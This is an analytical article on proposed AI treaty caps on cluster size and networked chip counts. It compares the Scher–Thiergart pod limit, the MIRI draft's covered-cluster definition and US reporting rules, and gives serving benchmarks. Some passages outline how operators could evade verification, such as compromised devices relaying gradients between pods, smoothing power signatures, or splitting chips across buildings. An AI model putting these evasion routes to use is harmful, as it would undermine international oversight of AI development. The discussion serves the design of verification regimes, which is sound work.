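# Caps on Cluster Size and Networked Chip Count in AI Treaties That Permit Serving

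## What a cap on networked chips is meant to do

A cap on networked chips is a proposed arms-control rule that limits how many AI chips, the processors built for the arithmetic of AI models, may be housed at one site or share one fast network. Treaty drafters are interested in it because it might separate training from serving, which use the same hardware. Training uses computation on data to change a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Serving, also called inference, runs a finished model to answer users' requests. Some proposed agreements would stop training above a certain size but allow serving, so that people keep the AI services they already have while nobody builds much more capable ones. Because the same chip can do both jobs, a treaty cannot separate them by banning a type of chip. It needs another criterion, and one candidate is how the chips are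 wired together.

### Chips, servers, pods and fabrics

The largest models do not fit in the memory of a single chip, so manufacturers put several chips in one server. *DualPath* (2026), a paper on data traffic in AI data centers, describes a standard Nvidia layout in which each server holds eight chips linked by NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection. Each chip also has its own network card for reaching chips in other servers. The cards, cables and switches that carry this traffic make up the fabric. A pod is a group of chips that the fast network joins tightly enough for them to work as one machine. It may be a single server, a rack or many racks, and the treaty proposals leave its size to be negotiated.

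Each server also has a network card for storage, which brings in datasets and saved models over a separate network and can be as fast as any of the other eight cards. This card matters to an inspector because a rule that slowed only the fabric would still leave every server with a fast way to send data out.

### Why training needs the fast network

Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once because a single pod would take far too long. In data parallelism, the most familiar way to divide the work, each pod holds a full copy of the model and gets a different slice of the next batch of text. Each pod uses its slice to compute how every weight should change. The result, called the gradient, has one number for each weight, so it is about as large as the model. The pods then pool their gradients, apply the average, and start the next batch from identical copies.

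When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, one such round took about six seconds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) shows that if a slow network stretched the exchange of gradients to a minute and the chips sat idle meanwhile, the run would take roughly ten times as long. Developers can also divide a model by layers, so that each pod holds some of the layers and passes intermediate results to the next pod. That traffic is heavy too, because each fragment of text is a long list of numbers when it passes between layers.

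Serving is different because the weights no longer change, so the copies of a model have nothing to average. An operator loads each copy onto as many chips as are needed to hold it in memory (around ten for some of the best models of 2024, though larger groups work more efficiently) and sends each request to whichever copy is free. The data entering and leaving the pod is text, encoded as tokens, which are word fragments of a few bytes each. Two copies can answer millions of people without exchanging any data. The chips inside each pod still exchange a lot of data, which is why nobody proposes to ban fast links altogether.

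For Llama, Scher and Thiergart estimate that ordinary training moves about 1.5 million times as much data in and out of a pod as serving does. When they allow for low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, their figures give a ratio of only about 150, though they call this adjustment rough. The proposal depends on this gap between training and serving, and its critics mostly argue about how quickly the gap is closing.

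### The proposal, and the alternatives to it

The treaty would permit small groups of chips, each with a fast network inside and a slow connection to everything outside, and would prohibit large fast networks. A company could run many such groups and serve customers from all of them, but it could not efficiently pool them for one big training run. Scher and Thiergart want to make large training perhaps a hundred times slower, which they think would be a strong deterrent, though they do not say it would be impossible.

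A cap on networked chips is attractive for a low-trust agreement because inspectors would not have to see the code, weights or data, which companies and governments guard most closely. Inspectors would count chips, examine cables and switches, and install cameras.

The rival methods examine the work itself, or traces of it:

- **Rerunning declared work.** A verifier repeats parts of what the operator reported, on computers that both sides trust, while sensors such as power meters help to establish that the reported work accounts for all the computing done, an approach that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out in detail.
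- **Reading network traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that records hashes, short digital fingerprints, of the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that a separate facility can later replay the work and compare.
- **Secure chips.** Security features inside the chips could log what they run for confidential analysis, provided that each side can trust the other's chip suppliers.
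- **Power draw.** *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular signal that synchronized training leaves in a site's electricity use, which an operator could smooth away with energy storage between the meter and the chips.

Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies in their survey still need to be built or stress-tested. Counting chips and cables seems to need little new technology by comparison, which is a good part of its appeal. A network cap can also complement other methods, because it narrows what a site can do and leaves a smaller range of activity for a rerun or a power meter to check.

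### From export control to treaty

The idea began as a way to relax export controls. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, tightened its limits on sales of AI chips to China and some other countries. In the same document it asked the public for technical solutions that would let it exempt some chips. As an example, BIS (2023) described a product containing up to 256 AI chips that could communicate quickly with one another, with a low limit on communication outside the set. The chips would identify one another by cryptographic signatures, and tamperproof hardware would hold the keys. A buyer could train small and medium models on such a product but would struggle to combine many of these products to train a large model.

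Within three months, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, took up the question in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024). Their version is the "fixed set", a pod of chips authorized to connect at high speed only to each other. It suits exported chips, which the seller can no longer monitor, because the restriction is built into the hardware, but this also makes it hard to develop. In the same month, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make on-chip controls secure enough.

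A fixed set also has a practical drawback, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and the operator has to replace them with chips that were not in the original set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes a more flexible design, the adjustable cap. Each chip carries a secure identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. The cap sets how many other chips it may connect to. A regulator can raise the cap for an operator with permission to do more, or lower it, in which case the chips reduce their connections. This flexibility creates a new vulnerability, since an attacker might forge the instruction that raises the cap.

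Both designs share a more worrying weakness. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between pods that are supposed to be separate. A cheater might therefore need to break only a handful of chips, whereas some other controls would require breaking every chip.

Scher and Thiergart credit the fixed set as their inspiration but put the restriction in the network equipment instead of the chip. Their pods connect to the outside through a device with a physical switch, which either limits the connection to the small amount of data that serving text requires or lets it run at full speed for occasional jobs such as loading a new model. Operators could retrofit this to chips they already own, so a treaty would not have to wait for a new generation of hardware, but inspectors would need access to the building. The arrangement is also easy to undo,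 which Scher and Thiergart consider both an advantage and a drawback. Governments may be more willing to sign if they can leave, but a government that leaves can quickly get its large cluster back.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a survey of twenty such mechanisms, supports this change of direction. It rates network restrictions inside the chip as speculative and limits on cluster size through outside infrastructure as achievable in the near term. Ansari also says that nobody has worked out which limits would stop frontier training and still leave room for legitimate high-performance computing. Scher and Thiergart's calculation does not answer this question, because it covers serving text and is of little help with other uses such as climate simulation, where chips also exchange large amounts of data.

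Some proposals still use the older, chip-based idea. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests chips that connect only to a list of approved partners, and rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a set of proposals for US policy, includes selling chips in fixed sets.

The fullest treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely cause human extinction. The draft appeared in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) and was revised in 2026. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which prohibits training above a fixed number of operations but preserves the use of current AI. It allows large clusters, but any "covered chip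 cluster", meaning one with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, must operate inside a monitored facility. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty's technical body may limit the bandwidth between chips at those facilities but is not required to.

### Two caps that are easy to confuse

The MIRI draft therefore contains one kind of cap and allows for another. The two serve different purposes, though people use the same words for both.

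An exemption threshold is the size below which a group of chips is not monitored, so nobody routinely checks how the owner has wired them. The draft sets it at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The threshold is meant to keep inspectors away from households and small users. It is safe because so few chips perform too few operations per second to finish a forbidden training run in a feasible time.

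A pod limit is the largest group of chips that may share a fast network inside a site that the owner has declared and inspectors watch. Scher and Thiergart's proposal uses this kind of cap, with 128 chips as its example. The site as a whole may have enormous computing power, and the limit works only as long as the connections between pods stay slow. A data center with a hundred pods of 128 H100s would comply, but it would be 800 times the size that the MIRI draft exempts from monitoring.

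If drafters mistakenly used 128 chips as the exemption threshold, they would exempt groups eight times as large as MIRI's from all supervision, and no one would be present to confirm that the outside connection was slow. If they mistakenly used 16 as the pod limit, they could make the largest current models costly or impossible to serve.

Some of the confusion probably dates from 2023, when the Commerce Department gave an example in which the two caps were the same, because the restricted network was the reason for exempting the product from the controls. That could work only if the chips themselves enforced the restriction. If ordinary network equipment enforces it instead, someone has to keep checking that equipment, so a pod limit cannot justify an exemption.

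Proposals also differ widely on how much to exempt. Baker and colleagues confine their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart, however, worry that several groups of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and conclude that inspectors may have to watch even relatively small data centers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives another reason for caution, since checks on chip use cover only monitored chips and running a model takes relatively few.

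Neither cap can be applied until the treaty specifies which chips to count together. If a company has 64 H100s in four rooms of one building, that rule determines whether it has one cluster that it must declare or four smaller ones that it need not.

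## Deciding what counts as one site

A rule for grouping chips is harder to write than a limit on size. Suppose the 64 H100s are split evenly among four rooms of one building, with no fast cable between the rooms. An inspector who counts by building finds one group of 64, while an inspector who counts by wiring finds four groups of 16, each just small enough to be exempt from the MIRI draft.

### A precedent in American law

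The United States has already written one such rule, for reporting. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. The order's text, available on the government's publishing site GovInfo, set three conditions for a cluster. Its machines had to be in a single data center, they had to be "transitively" connected by a network of over 100 Gbit/s (billion bits per second), and together they had to be able, in theory, to perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that if server A connects to B and B connects to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even though no cable runs between them. Without that word, an owner could describe a hall of thousands of servers as a collection of separate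 pairs.

The order defined the size condition less carefully. It set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second but named no number format. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold is about 101,000 H100s. The same chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which lowers the threshold to about 51,000. Manufacturers often advertise a further doubling, called sparsity, for cases in which the chip can skip zeros, and counting it lowers the threshold to about 25,000. An owner of 40,000 H100s could therefore have argued that they were above or below the threshold.

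In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule that raised the network speed to 300 Gbit/s (Federal Register, 2024), as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) also noted. The new speed is easy to confuse with the order's, because BIS wrote in the notice that it had included the order's technical conditions, then listed updated ones. BIS also excluded sparsity and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, so two buildings with a fast enough link between them would have counted as one cluster. It gave no reasons for these changes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had made the rule final.

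How much the higher speed matters depends on where it is measured, which neither text specifies. A typical A100 server has eight network cards of 200 Gbit/s each, while the cards in an H100 server, one generation newer, run at 400 Gbit/s each. If the limit applies to a single connection, 300 Gbit/s excludes the A100 servers, which 100 Gbit/s would include. If it applies to all the traffic leaving a server, both figures include both generations. Treaty drafters who borrow this wording have to specify where the speed is measured.

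### MIRI's covered chip cluster

Scher and colleagues needed a threshold about 6,000 times lower than the American one, and it had to work against governments that might be trying to cheat. Their definition of a "covered chip cluster" has a size test and a grouping test. A group is large enough to be covered if its chips have more computing speed than 16 H100s, or more than the 1,280 GB of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips) that 16 H100s have. Chips belong to one group if they meet any one of three conditions: they are physically co-located, the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or they are "networked to perform workloads together".

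The wording still needs work. It begins with "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", and any 17 H100s form a set, wherever they are. The draft's examples show that this reading is not intended, but a final text could not rely on the examples to rule it out.

If co-location is the test, the four rooms hold one cluster of 64, and the owner must declare it. The inspector only has to count and can ignore whether cables connect the rooms. This is sensible because the owner could install cables after the inspector leaves.

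The bandwidth test counts chips in different buildings as one group if a fast line connects them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links inside AI data centers but faster than almost any internet connection to a home or an ordinary workplace. The limit applies to total bandwidth, so an owner cannot get around it by using many slow cables. But the total also grows with the number of servers. Thirty offices that each have one server and an ordinary 1 Gbit/s connection have 30 Gbit/s in total. Whether they count as one group depends on whether an internet connection is a connection "between" servers, which the draft does not specify.

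The last grouping test sets no minimum connection speed, so that it covers chips that train together over slow links. It depends on how the owner uses the chips, which an inspector cannot establish by counting them. MIRI concedes this problem. The 2025 text already prohibited a secret training network made up of many small groups, but if one group was discovered, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger network. The test may also cover uses that the treaty is supposed to permit. A company that serves one model from ten offices, and sends each request to whichever office is free, has arguably networked its chips to perform a workload together.

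The memory test dates from April 2026. The first version of the definition, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had only the speed test. A MIRI researcher reviewed the literature on training across many small sites, simulated it, and concluded that the speed test alone left too much room for secret training. Memory determines how large a model a group of chips can hold, so a limit on memory makes each unmonitored group less useful. A secret network would then cost considerably more and need several times as many sites, each visited by technicians who might reveal it. This conclusion extrapolates from published experiments to larger scales that nobody has tried, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is hard to dispute that a memory limit makes secret training harder.

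### Speed, memory, chips or power

Scher and colleagues use computing speed as their main unit because the training ceiling is a number of operations, which is speed multiplied by time. They consider memory less important for this purpose. That is slightly at odds with the amended definition, in which too much memory alone is enough to make a group count.

The units often give different results. The table below applies the definition to the draft's examples and a few other groups of chips, assuming each group is in one building. The speeds are manufacturers' ratings for 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity.

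| Group of chips | Chips | Speed in H100-equivalents | Memory in GB | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two eight-chip H100 servers | 16 | 16 | 1,280 | Neither |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers | 24 | 24 | 1,920 | Both |
| Fifty A100s with 80 GB each | 50 | 15.8 | 4,000 | Memory |
| Two eight-chip H200 servers | 16 | 16 | 2,256 | Memory |
| Pod of Google TPU v6e chips | 32 | 29.7 | 1,024 | Speed |
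| One eight-chip B200 server | 8 | 18.2 | 1,440 | Both |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | about 160 | about 13,400 | Both |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | about 300 | about 49,000 | Both |

The fifty A100s are just under the speed limit but have three times the permitted memory. The TPU pod has nearly twice the permitted speed but is under the memory limit. Neither test alone would catch both groups, which is a good reason to have both tests. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory, so the 2026 amendment covers a cluster of two H200 servers that the earlier text would have exempted.

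Counting chips would be the simplest method for an inspector, who would need no equipment beyond a flashlight. But by chip count, the NVL72 rack is less than 50 percent larger than the fifty A100s, though it is ten times as fast. It is also unclear what counts as one chip. Nvidia's B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package, and Cerebras, an American manufacturer, sells a single processor that takes up most of a silicon wafer. And a fixed limit on the number of chips allows more computing power every time chips improve.

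Measuring speed avoids this, but an inspector cannot see a chip's speed. He has to identify the model and look up its rating, and ratings can differ even within one generation of chips. Nvidia rates the chips in its NVL72 rack higher than those of the same generation in an ordinary server, and its figure would put the rack at about 180 H100-equivalents instead of 160. Ratings also depend on the number format. To deal with this, the draft borrows a measure from US export controls called total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 gets nearly the same score, 15,824, with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so this measure largely removes the ambiguity in the 2023 order. The ambiguity remains for chips designed to favor very short numbers, because they score higher on total processing performance than on 16-bit speed, and the draft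 permits either measure. A treaty would need an agreed list of ratings and a way to test chips that a party designs for itself.

Power is the preferred unit for very large facilities. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, a July 2025 order, defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, enough for roughly 70,000 H100s and their cooling. Outsiders can estimate power from substations and cooling equipment without entering the building. Power cannot be used to detect small clusters, because sixteen H100s draw only about 20 kilowatts, as much as three home chargers for electric cars, and nobody could pick that out of a city's demand. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so a fixed power limit would allow more computing over time, as would a fixed limit on chip count.

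The limit will need revising whatever unit it uses. A single B200 server, an ordinary product that many university departments might want, already exceeds MIRI's limit. But Scher and colleagues think the limit may have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. Their draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it.

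### One roof or separate buildings

The most consequential choice is whether several small groups of chips may share a building and still count as small. Scher and Thiergart would allow this if the links between the groups stay slow. The owner would keep the building, power supply and cooling, and inspectors would have one place to visit, though they would have to keep monitoring the network equipment there.

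The stricter alternative is to put each small group of chips in its own building. To combine the groups, the owner would have to lay or rent fiber, or truck the chips to one place, which would take longer and be easier to notice than moving cables inside a hall. But a single data center with 100,000 chips would become 782 buildings of 128 chips each. For comparison, Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide. Low-communication training would also make separate buildings less of a barrier than they once were.

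Like this stricter design, the MIRI draft counts all co-located chips together, but it favors concentrating chips in fewer places. Counting them together brings a large site under monitoring without requiring the owner to break it up. Governments must not spread their chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the technical body can order them to consolidate further. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

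The two proposals are compatible if inspectors count differently for each cap. They should count chips by building for the exemption threshold, regardless of wiring, but can count by wiring for the pod limit, which applies only at declared sites. If the pod limit were 128, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, the company with 64 H100s could connect all of its chips into a single pod. Separate buildings make sense mainly for a government that will accept occasional visits but not permanent monitoring, and even then the gain in warning time has to be worth hundreds of extra sites.

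### Neighbors, tenants and mixed halls

Counting by building requires a rule for where a building ends. The MIRI draft does not define "co-located", though one of its examples is three H100 servers "residing in the same building". Suppose five sheds on one plot of land hold 16 H100s each. If the links between the sheds exceed 25 Gbit/s in total, the bandwidth test makes them one cluster. If there are no links, the only remaining rule is a clause that forbids governments to split up chips in order to escape the definition. To apply that clause, an inspector has to show why the owner chose this layout, and a university with chips in five departments might have the same layout for innocent reasons.

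A drafter could replace the question of motive with a measurable test, counting together all chips inside one fence, behind one electricity connection, or within a set distance of each other, such as a kilometer. Distance is the easiest to check from a map, but in a city it would group chips that belong to unrelated owners. An electricity connection is harder to dispute, but an owner can ask the utility for a second one.

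The newest American rule can count the computing power of several linked data centers together. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to supply a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls this amount a "significant volume of computing power", and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 758 H100s. The total may come from one data center or from several "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

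This test is hard to evade by splitting chips among separate sheds, and it needs no figure for network speed. But it would poorly suit a treaty that permits serving. Companies that serve a model from many places routinely balance the workload among them, so most of their sites would count as one, even if the connections were slow. A treaty could use the test only if it excluded sites that share nothing except customers' requests.

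A cluster can also have more than one owner. The 2024 reporting proposal put the duty to report on whoever acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster. If two companies had each bought 60,000 H100s and joined them into one network, the whole would have exceeded 10^20 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but each company could have said that it possessed only half of a cluster. MIRI's definition does not mention owners, so a government cannot shrink a cluster on paper by dividing it among subsidiaries. However, this definition burdens tenants. Many data centers rent space to dozens of customers, and five startups with one eight-chip H100 server each would together form a cluster of 40 chips, though none of them would know what the others had installed. Only the landlord could add up the chips, so in practice the landlord would have to declare them.

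Without some exception, the limit could also apply to people the drafters mean to leave alone. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scores about a third of an H100 on total processing performance, so 48 of them exceed the limit. An internet café with fifty such gaming computers in one building, under one owner and on one local network, could therefore be over it. Exempting separate households would not help the café. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, which would have to exclude gaming cards or set a minimum speed below which a chip does not count. A minimum speed, however, would encourage people to assemble large collections of slow chips.

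Many data centers hold both AI chips and ordinary servers. The MIRI draft calls for governments to avoid this because it makes it harder to verify what the AI chips are doing. It cites the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union could not keep intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites. Its commentary acknowledges, however, that separating the hardware may be more trouble than monitoring it all together. Because there is no sharp line between AI chips and other hardware, Scher and colleagues propose counting all hardware that its owner could configure to train or run AI, whatever its current use. Their examples include "every supercomputer", which would include machines used for weather forecasting.

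## How many chips a site needs to serve models commercially

A cap set too low would prohibit serving along with training. A pod needs at least enough chips to hold the model in memory, and this minimum is easy to calculate. Most operators use several times that many chips so that they can produce answers at a speed and price customers will accept.

### The memory floor

All of a model's weights normally have to sit in accelerator memory during serving, because fetching them from disk for every token would be far too slow. The smallest workable number of chips is therefore:

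chips = (parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory) ÷ usable memory per chip

An operator can store each of the model's parameters, or weights, at 16 bits (two bytes), 8 bits (one byte) or 4 bits (half a byte), usually losing some quality at the lower settings. Working memory (the KV cache) holds intermediate results for every token of every active conversation, so that the chips need not reprocess the whole text before generating each new token. The serving software also needs some memory. The figures below assume that 90 percent of an H100's 80 GB, or 72 GB, is usable.

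Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB at 16 bits. As Scher and Thiergart point out, it does not fit on a server with eight H100s, which has only 640 GB of memory. The weights alone need 12 chips, which in practice means two servers, or 16 chips. The table gives the same calculation for other models.

| Model and precision | Weights in GB | H100s for the weights alone | H100s in whole servers | Memory left in GB |
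|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16 bits | 810 | 12 | 16 | 342 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8 bits | 405 | 6 | 8 | 171 |
| DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters), 8 bits | 671 | 10 | 16 | 481 |
| A trillion-parameter model, 8 bits | 1,000 | 14 | 16 | 152 |
| A trillion-parameter model, 4 bits | 500 | 7 | 8 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion), 4 bits | 800 | 12 | 16 | 352 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion), mostly 4 bits | 1,560 | 22 | 24 | 168 |

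The memory left over after loading the weights determines how many people the pod can serve at once. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), an analysis of serving costs, uses a working memory of 70 KB per token for a model of DeepSeek's design. A conversation of 8,192 tokens therefore takes about 0.57 GB, and a coding session of 140,000 tokens takes 9.8 GB. If the trillion-parameter model needs the same amount per token, eight H100s at 4 bits can hold about 130 of these conversations or seven of the coding sessions, and sixteen can hold about 1,100 conversations or 66 coding sessions. Doubling the chips multiplies the capacity by almost nine because the second server does not need another copy of the weights.

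Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is among the largest models that anyone can download. *Kimi K3*, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and a post on the Hugging Face forum puts the released files at 1.56 TB. K3.1 Pro, which Kimi announced in October 2026, is the same model with further training. K3's weights exceed the MIRI draft's memory limit of 1,280 GB, so an exempt site could not hold the model in memory at its released precision.

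A site needs fewer of the newer chips because each has more memory. According to the forum post, Kimi K3 fits on eight Nvidia B300s, which have 288 GB each, but needs sixteen B200s. CoreWeave, a cloud company, ran DeepSeek R1 on four GB300s instead of the sixteen H100s it had needed before, and each GB300 produced more than six times as much output as an H100. Leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models. A model with ten trillion parameters at 4 bits, more than three times the size of Kimi K3, would need 70 H100s or 20 B300s to hold its weights.

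### Why operators use more chips than the floor

To generate a token, the chips have to read all the weights that the token uses from memory. If they process tokens for a hundred users together, they only have to read the weights once. A larger batch therefore lowers the cost per token, but each user waits longer for the next token. In one set-up in *InferenceX Articles*, a collection of tests by the AI hardware research firm SemiAnalysis, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Large batches also need a lot of working memory, which is one reason to have more chips.

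Most large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which gives operators a further reason to use more chips. Each layer contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts per layer and sends each token through six, plus one that every token uses. According to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, spreading the experts over sixteen chips instead of four cuts the number each chip holds per layer from 96 to 24, which frees memory for conversations. Each expert also receives tokens from a larger pool of users, so the chip does more work each time it reads that expert's weights. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) finds that adding servers to one set-up raises the output of each server.

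Spreading the experts across chips creates a lot of traffic, because the chips have to send each token to its experts and collect the results at every layer. For DeepSeek R1, that means about 120 exchanges per token. A chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can send 900 GB per second to the others in the rack, while a chip in an ordinary eight-chip server can send 50 GB per second to other servers. Chips sit idle when the exchanges take longer than the arithmetic they accompany.

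Operators also use separate groups of chips for the two stages of answering. Reading the prompt (prefill) handles all its tokens at once and mostly needs arithmetic, while writing the answer (decode) goes token by token and mostly needs memory speed. When both stages run on the same chips, a long prompt interrupts other users' answers. Separating the stages avoids this, but the working memory for each prompt then has to move from the prefill chips to the decode chips. At 70 KB per token, a 2,000-token prompt produces 140 MB, which would take about 19 minutes to cross a 1 Mb/s link, the example limit that Scher and Thiergart give for traffic leaving a pod. Under such a limit, both groups have to be in the same pod, so the cap has to be large enough for both.

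### The layouts DeepSeek published

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published unusually detailed accounts of how it serves its models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes minimum units of 32 chips for reading prompts and 320 chips for writing answers. Each chip in the 320-chip unit held one expert per layer. To keep any chip from becoming a bottleneck, 64 of them held copies of the busiest experts and of the shared expert that every token uses.

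Within a few months DeepSeek had a smaller layout. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes it as 32 chips for reading and 144 for writing, with each writing chip holding two routed experts and a copy of the shared one. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. The supposed minimum for writing had fallen by more than half on the same kind of chip, which is a good reason not to treat any company's current layout as a requirement.

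DeepSeek also reported its traffic for 24 hours in February 2025. Each eight-chip server assigned to generating output produced about 14,800 tokens per second, or 1,850 per chip, and each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) described an open-source system that nearly matched DeepSeek's reported throughput with a total of 96 H100s. It generated 22,300 tokens per second per server, or about 2,800 per chip, at a cost of $0.20 per million output tokens. The higher figure does not mean that the smaller system was better, because it came from a benchmark with uniform 2,000-token prompts, which are easier to serve than live traffic. But the result is strong evidence that a company could serve this model cheaply with fewer than 128 chips of that generation.

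### Measurements from 2026

SemiAnalysis publishes results for many layouts of the same model. The table shows some of its May 2026 tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Throughput includes both tokens read and tokens written. All the chips tested were in 72-chip racks, but most layouts used only part of a rack.

| Chips used (reading + writing) | Chip | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per user |
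|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (8 + 8) | GB200 | 6,036 | 21.6 |
| 24 (16 + 8) | GB200 | 8,153 | 18.5 |
| 32 (24 + 8) | GB200 | 8,933 | 15.3 |
| 40 (8 + 32) | GB200 | 2,005 | 28.3 |
| 24 (16 + 8) | GB300 | 10,214 | 17.6 |
| 32 (24 + 8) | GB300 | 11,056 | 13.1 |
| 60 (28 + 32) | GB300 | 6,812 | 25.9 |

The best layouts for the cheapest service used 32 chips. Going from 16 to 32 GB200s raised the output per chip by almost half, but part of that gain came from serving each user more slowly. The layouts with 40 and 60 chips were aimed at faster answers. SemiAnalysis attributes the large difference between those two mainly to the GB300's extra memory, which allows a layout that doesn't fit on the GB200.

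The effect of the fast network's size is easier to see among chips of one generation. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares the 72-chip rack with ordinary eight-chip servers. At 25 tokens per second per user, the rack produced 14,125 tokens per second per chip, 15 percent more than the servers' 12,292, but the cost per token was almost equal because the servers are cheaper to run. At 100 tokens per second per user, the rack produced 2.2 times as much per chip, and at 125 it produced 4.4 times as much, for about a quarter of the cost. At 250, the servers were slightly ahead.

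The gap is largest at middling speeds because exchanges between experts are the main bottleneck there. At slow speeds, each chip has enough arithmetic to do that the exchanges can run at the same time, and the best rack layout split the experts over only four chips. SemiAnalysis found a similar pattern in a later comparison of the B300 and GB300. The GB300 rack was 86 percent ahead per chip at 73 tokens per second per user and 270 percent ahead at 126.

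These comparisons probably understate the harm from a strict eight-chip cap. The B200 layouts used groups of up to 44 chips across several servers, with reading and writing on separate chips. Under an eight-chip cap, the operator would have to run both tasks on the same eight chips or divide the eight between them.

Small networks also did well in some tests. A SemiAnalysis benchmark replays real coding-agent sessions, in which the chips can reuse most of each prompt from earlier turns. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 110 tokens per second per user, the B200 servers produced 14 percent more output per chip than the GB200 rack. Compared with the newer GB300 rack, they produced less than half as much per chip at 96 tokens per second but 15 percent more at 159. These reversals suggest that software tuning matters a lot, and drafters should not rely on any single ratio.

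Older models without experts also gain from larger networks. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* reports that a 72-chip rack running Llama 3.1 405B produced nearly 50 percent more output per chip than an eight-chip server. The network accounts for only part of the difference, because the rack also used separate chips for reading prompts and writing responses, and the server did not.

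There is little evidence that connecting more than 72 chips makes each chip more productive. StorageReview reports that in an industry benchmark of DeepSeek R1, four connected GB300 racks, with 288 chips in all, processed 2,494,310 tokens per second without limits on waiting time and 1,555,110 with them, or about 8,700 and 5,400 per chip. *NVIDIA Sets New MLPerf Inference Records* gives 9,821 and 8,064 per chip for the 72-chip GB300 NVL72 in the same tests. The larger system's lower output per chip may reflect less careful tuning.

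### Is 128 the right number?

Scher and Thiergart took their example of 128 chips from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, not from serving. Each copy of the model occupied 128 H100s for most of that run. For serving, Scher and Thiergart used data from a 16-chip setup that generated about 1,000 tokens per second, or roughly 60 per chip. They warn that output per chip probably changes with pod size, and that there was little public data on large serving clusters.

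Later evidence supports the number fairly well, though the reasoning behind it was weak. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a follow-up to the proposal, puts the number of chips that work closely together on one copy of a model at dozens or the low hundreds. The hosting company Northflank reports that Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips for Kimi K3. LMSYS used 96 chips, and none of the SemiAnalysis layouts above needed more than 60.

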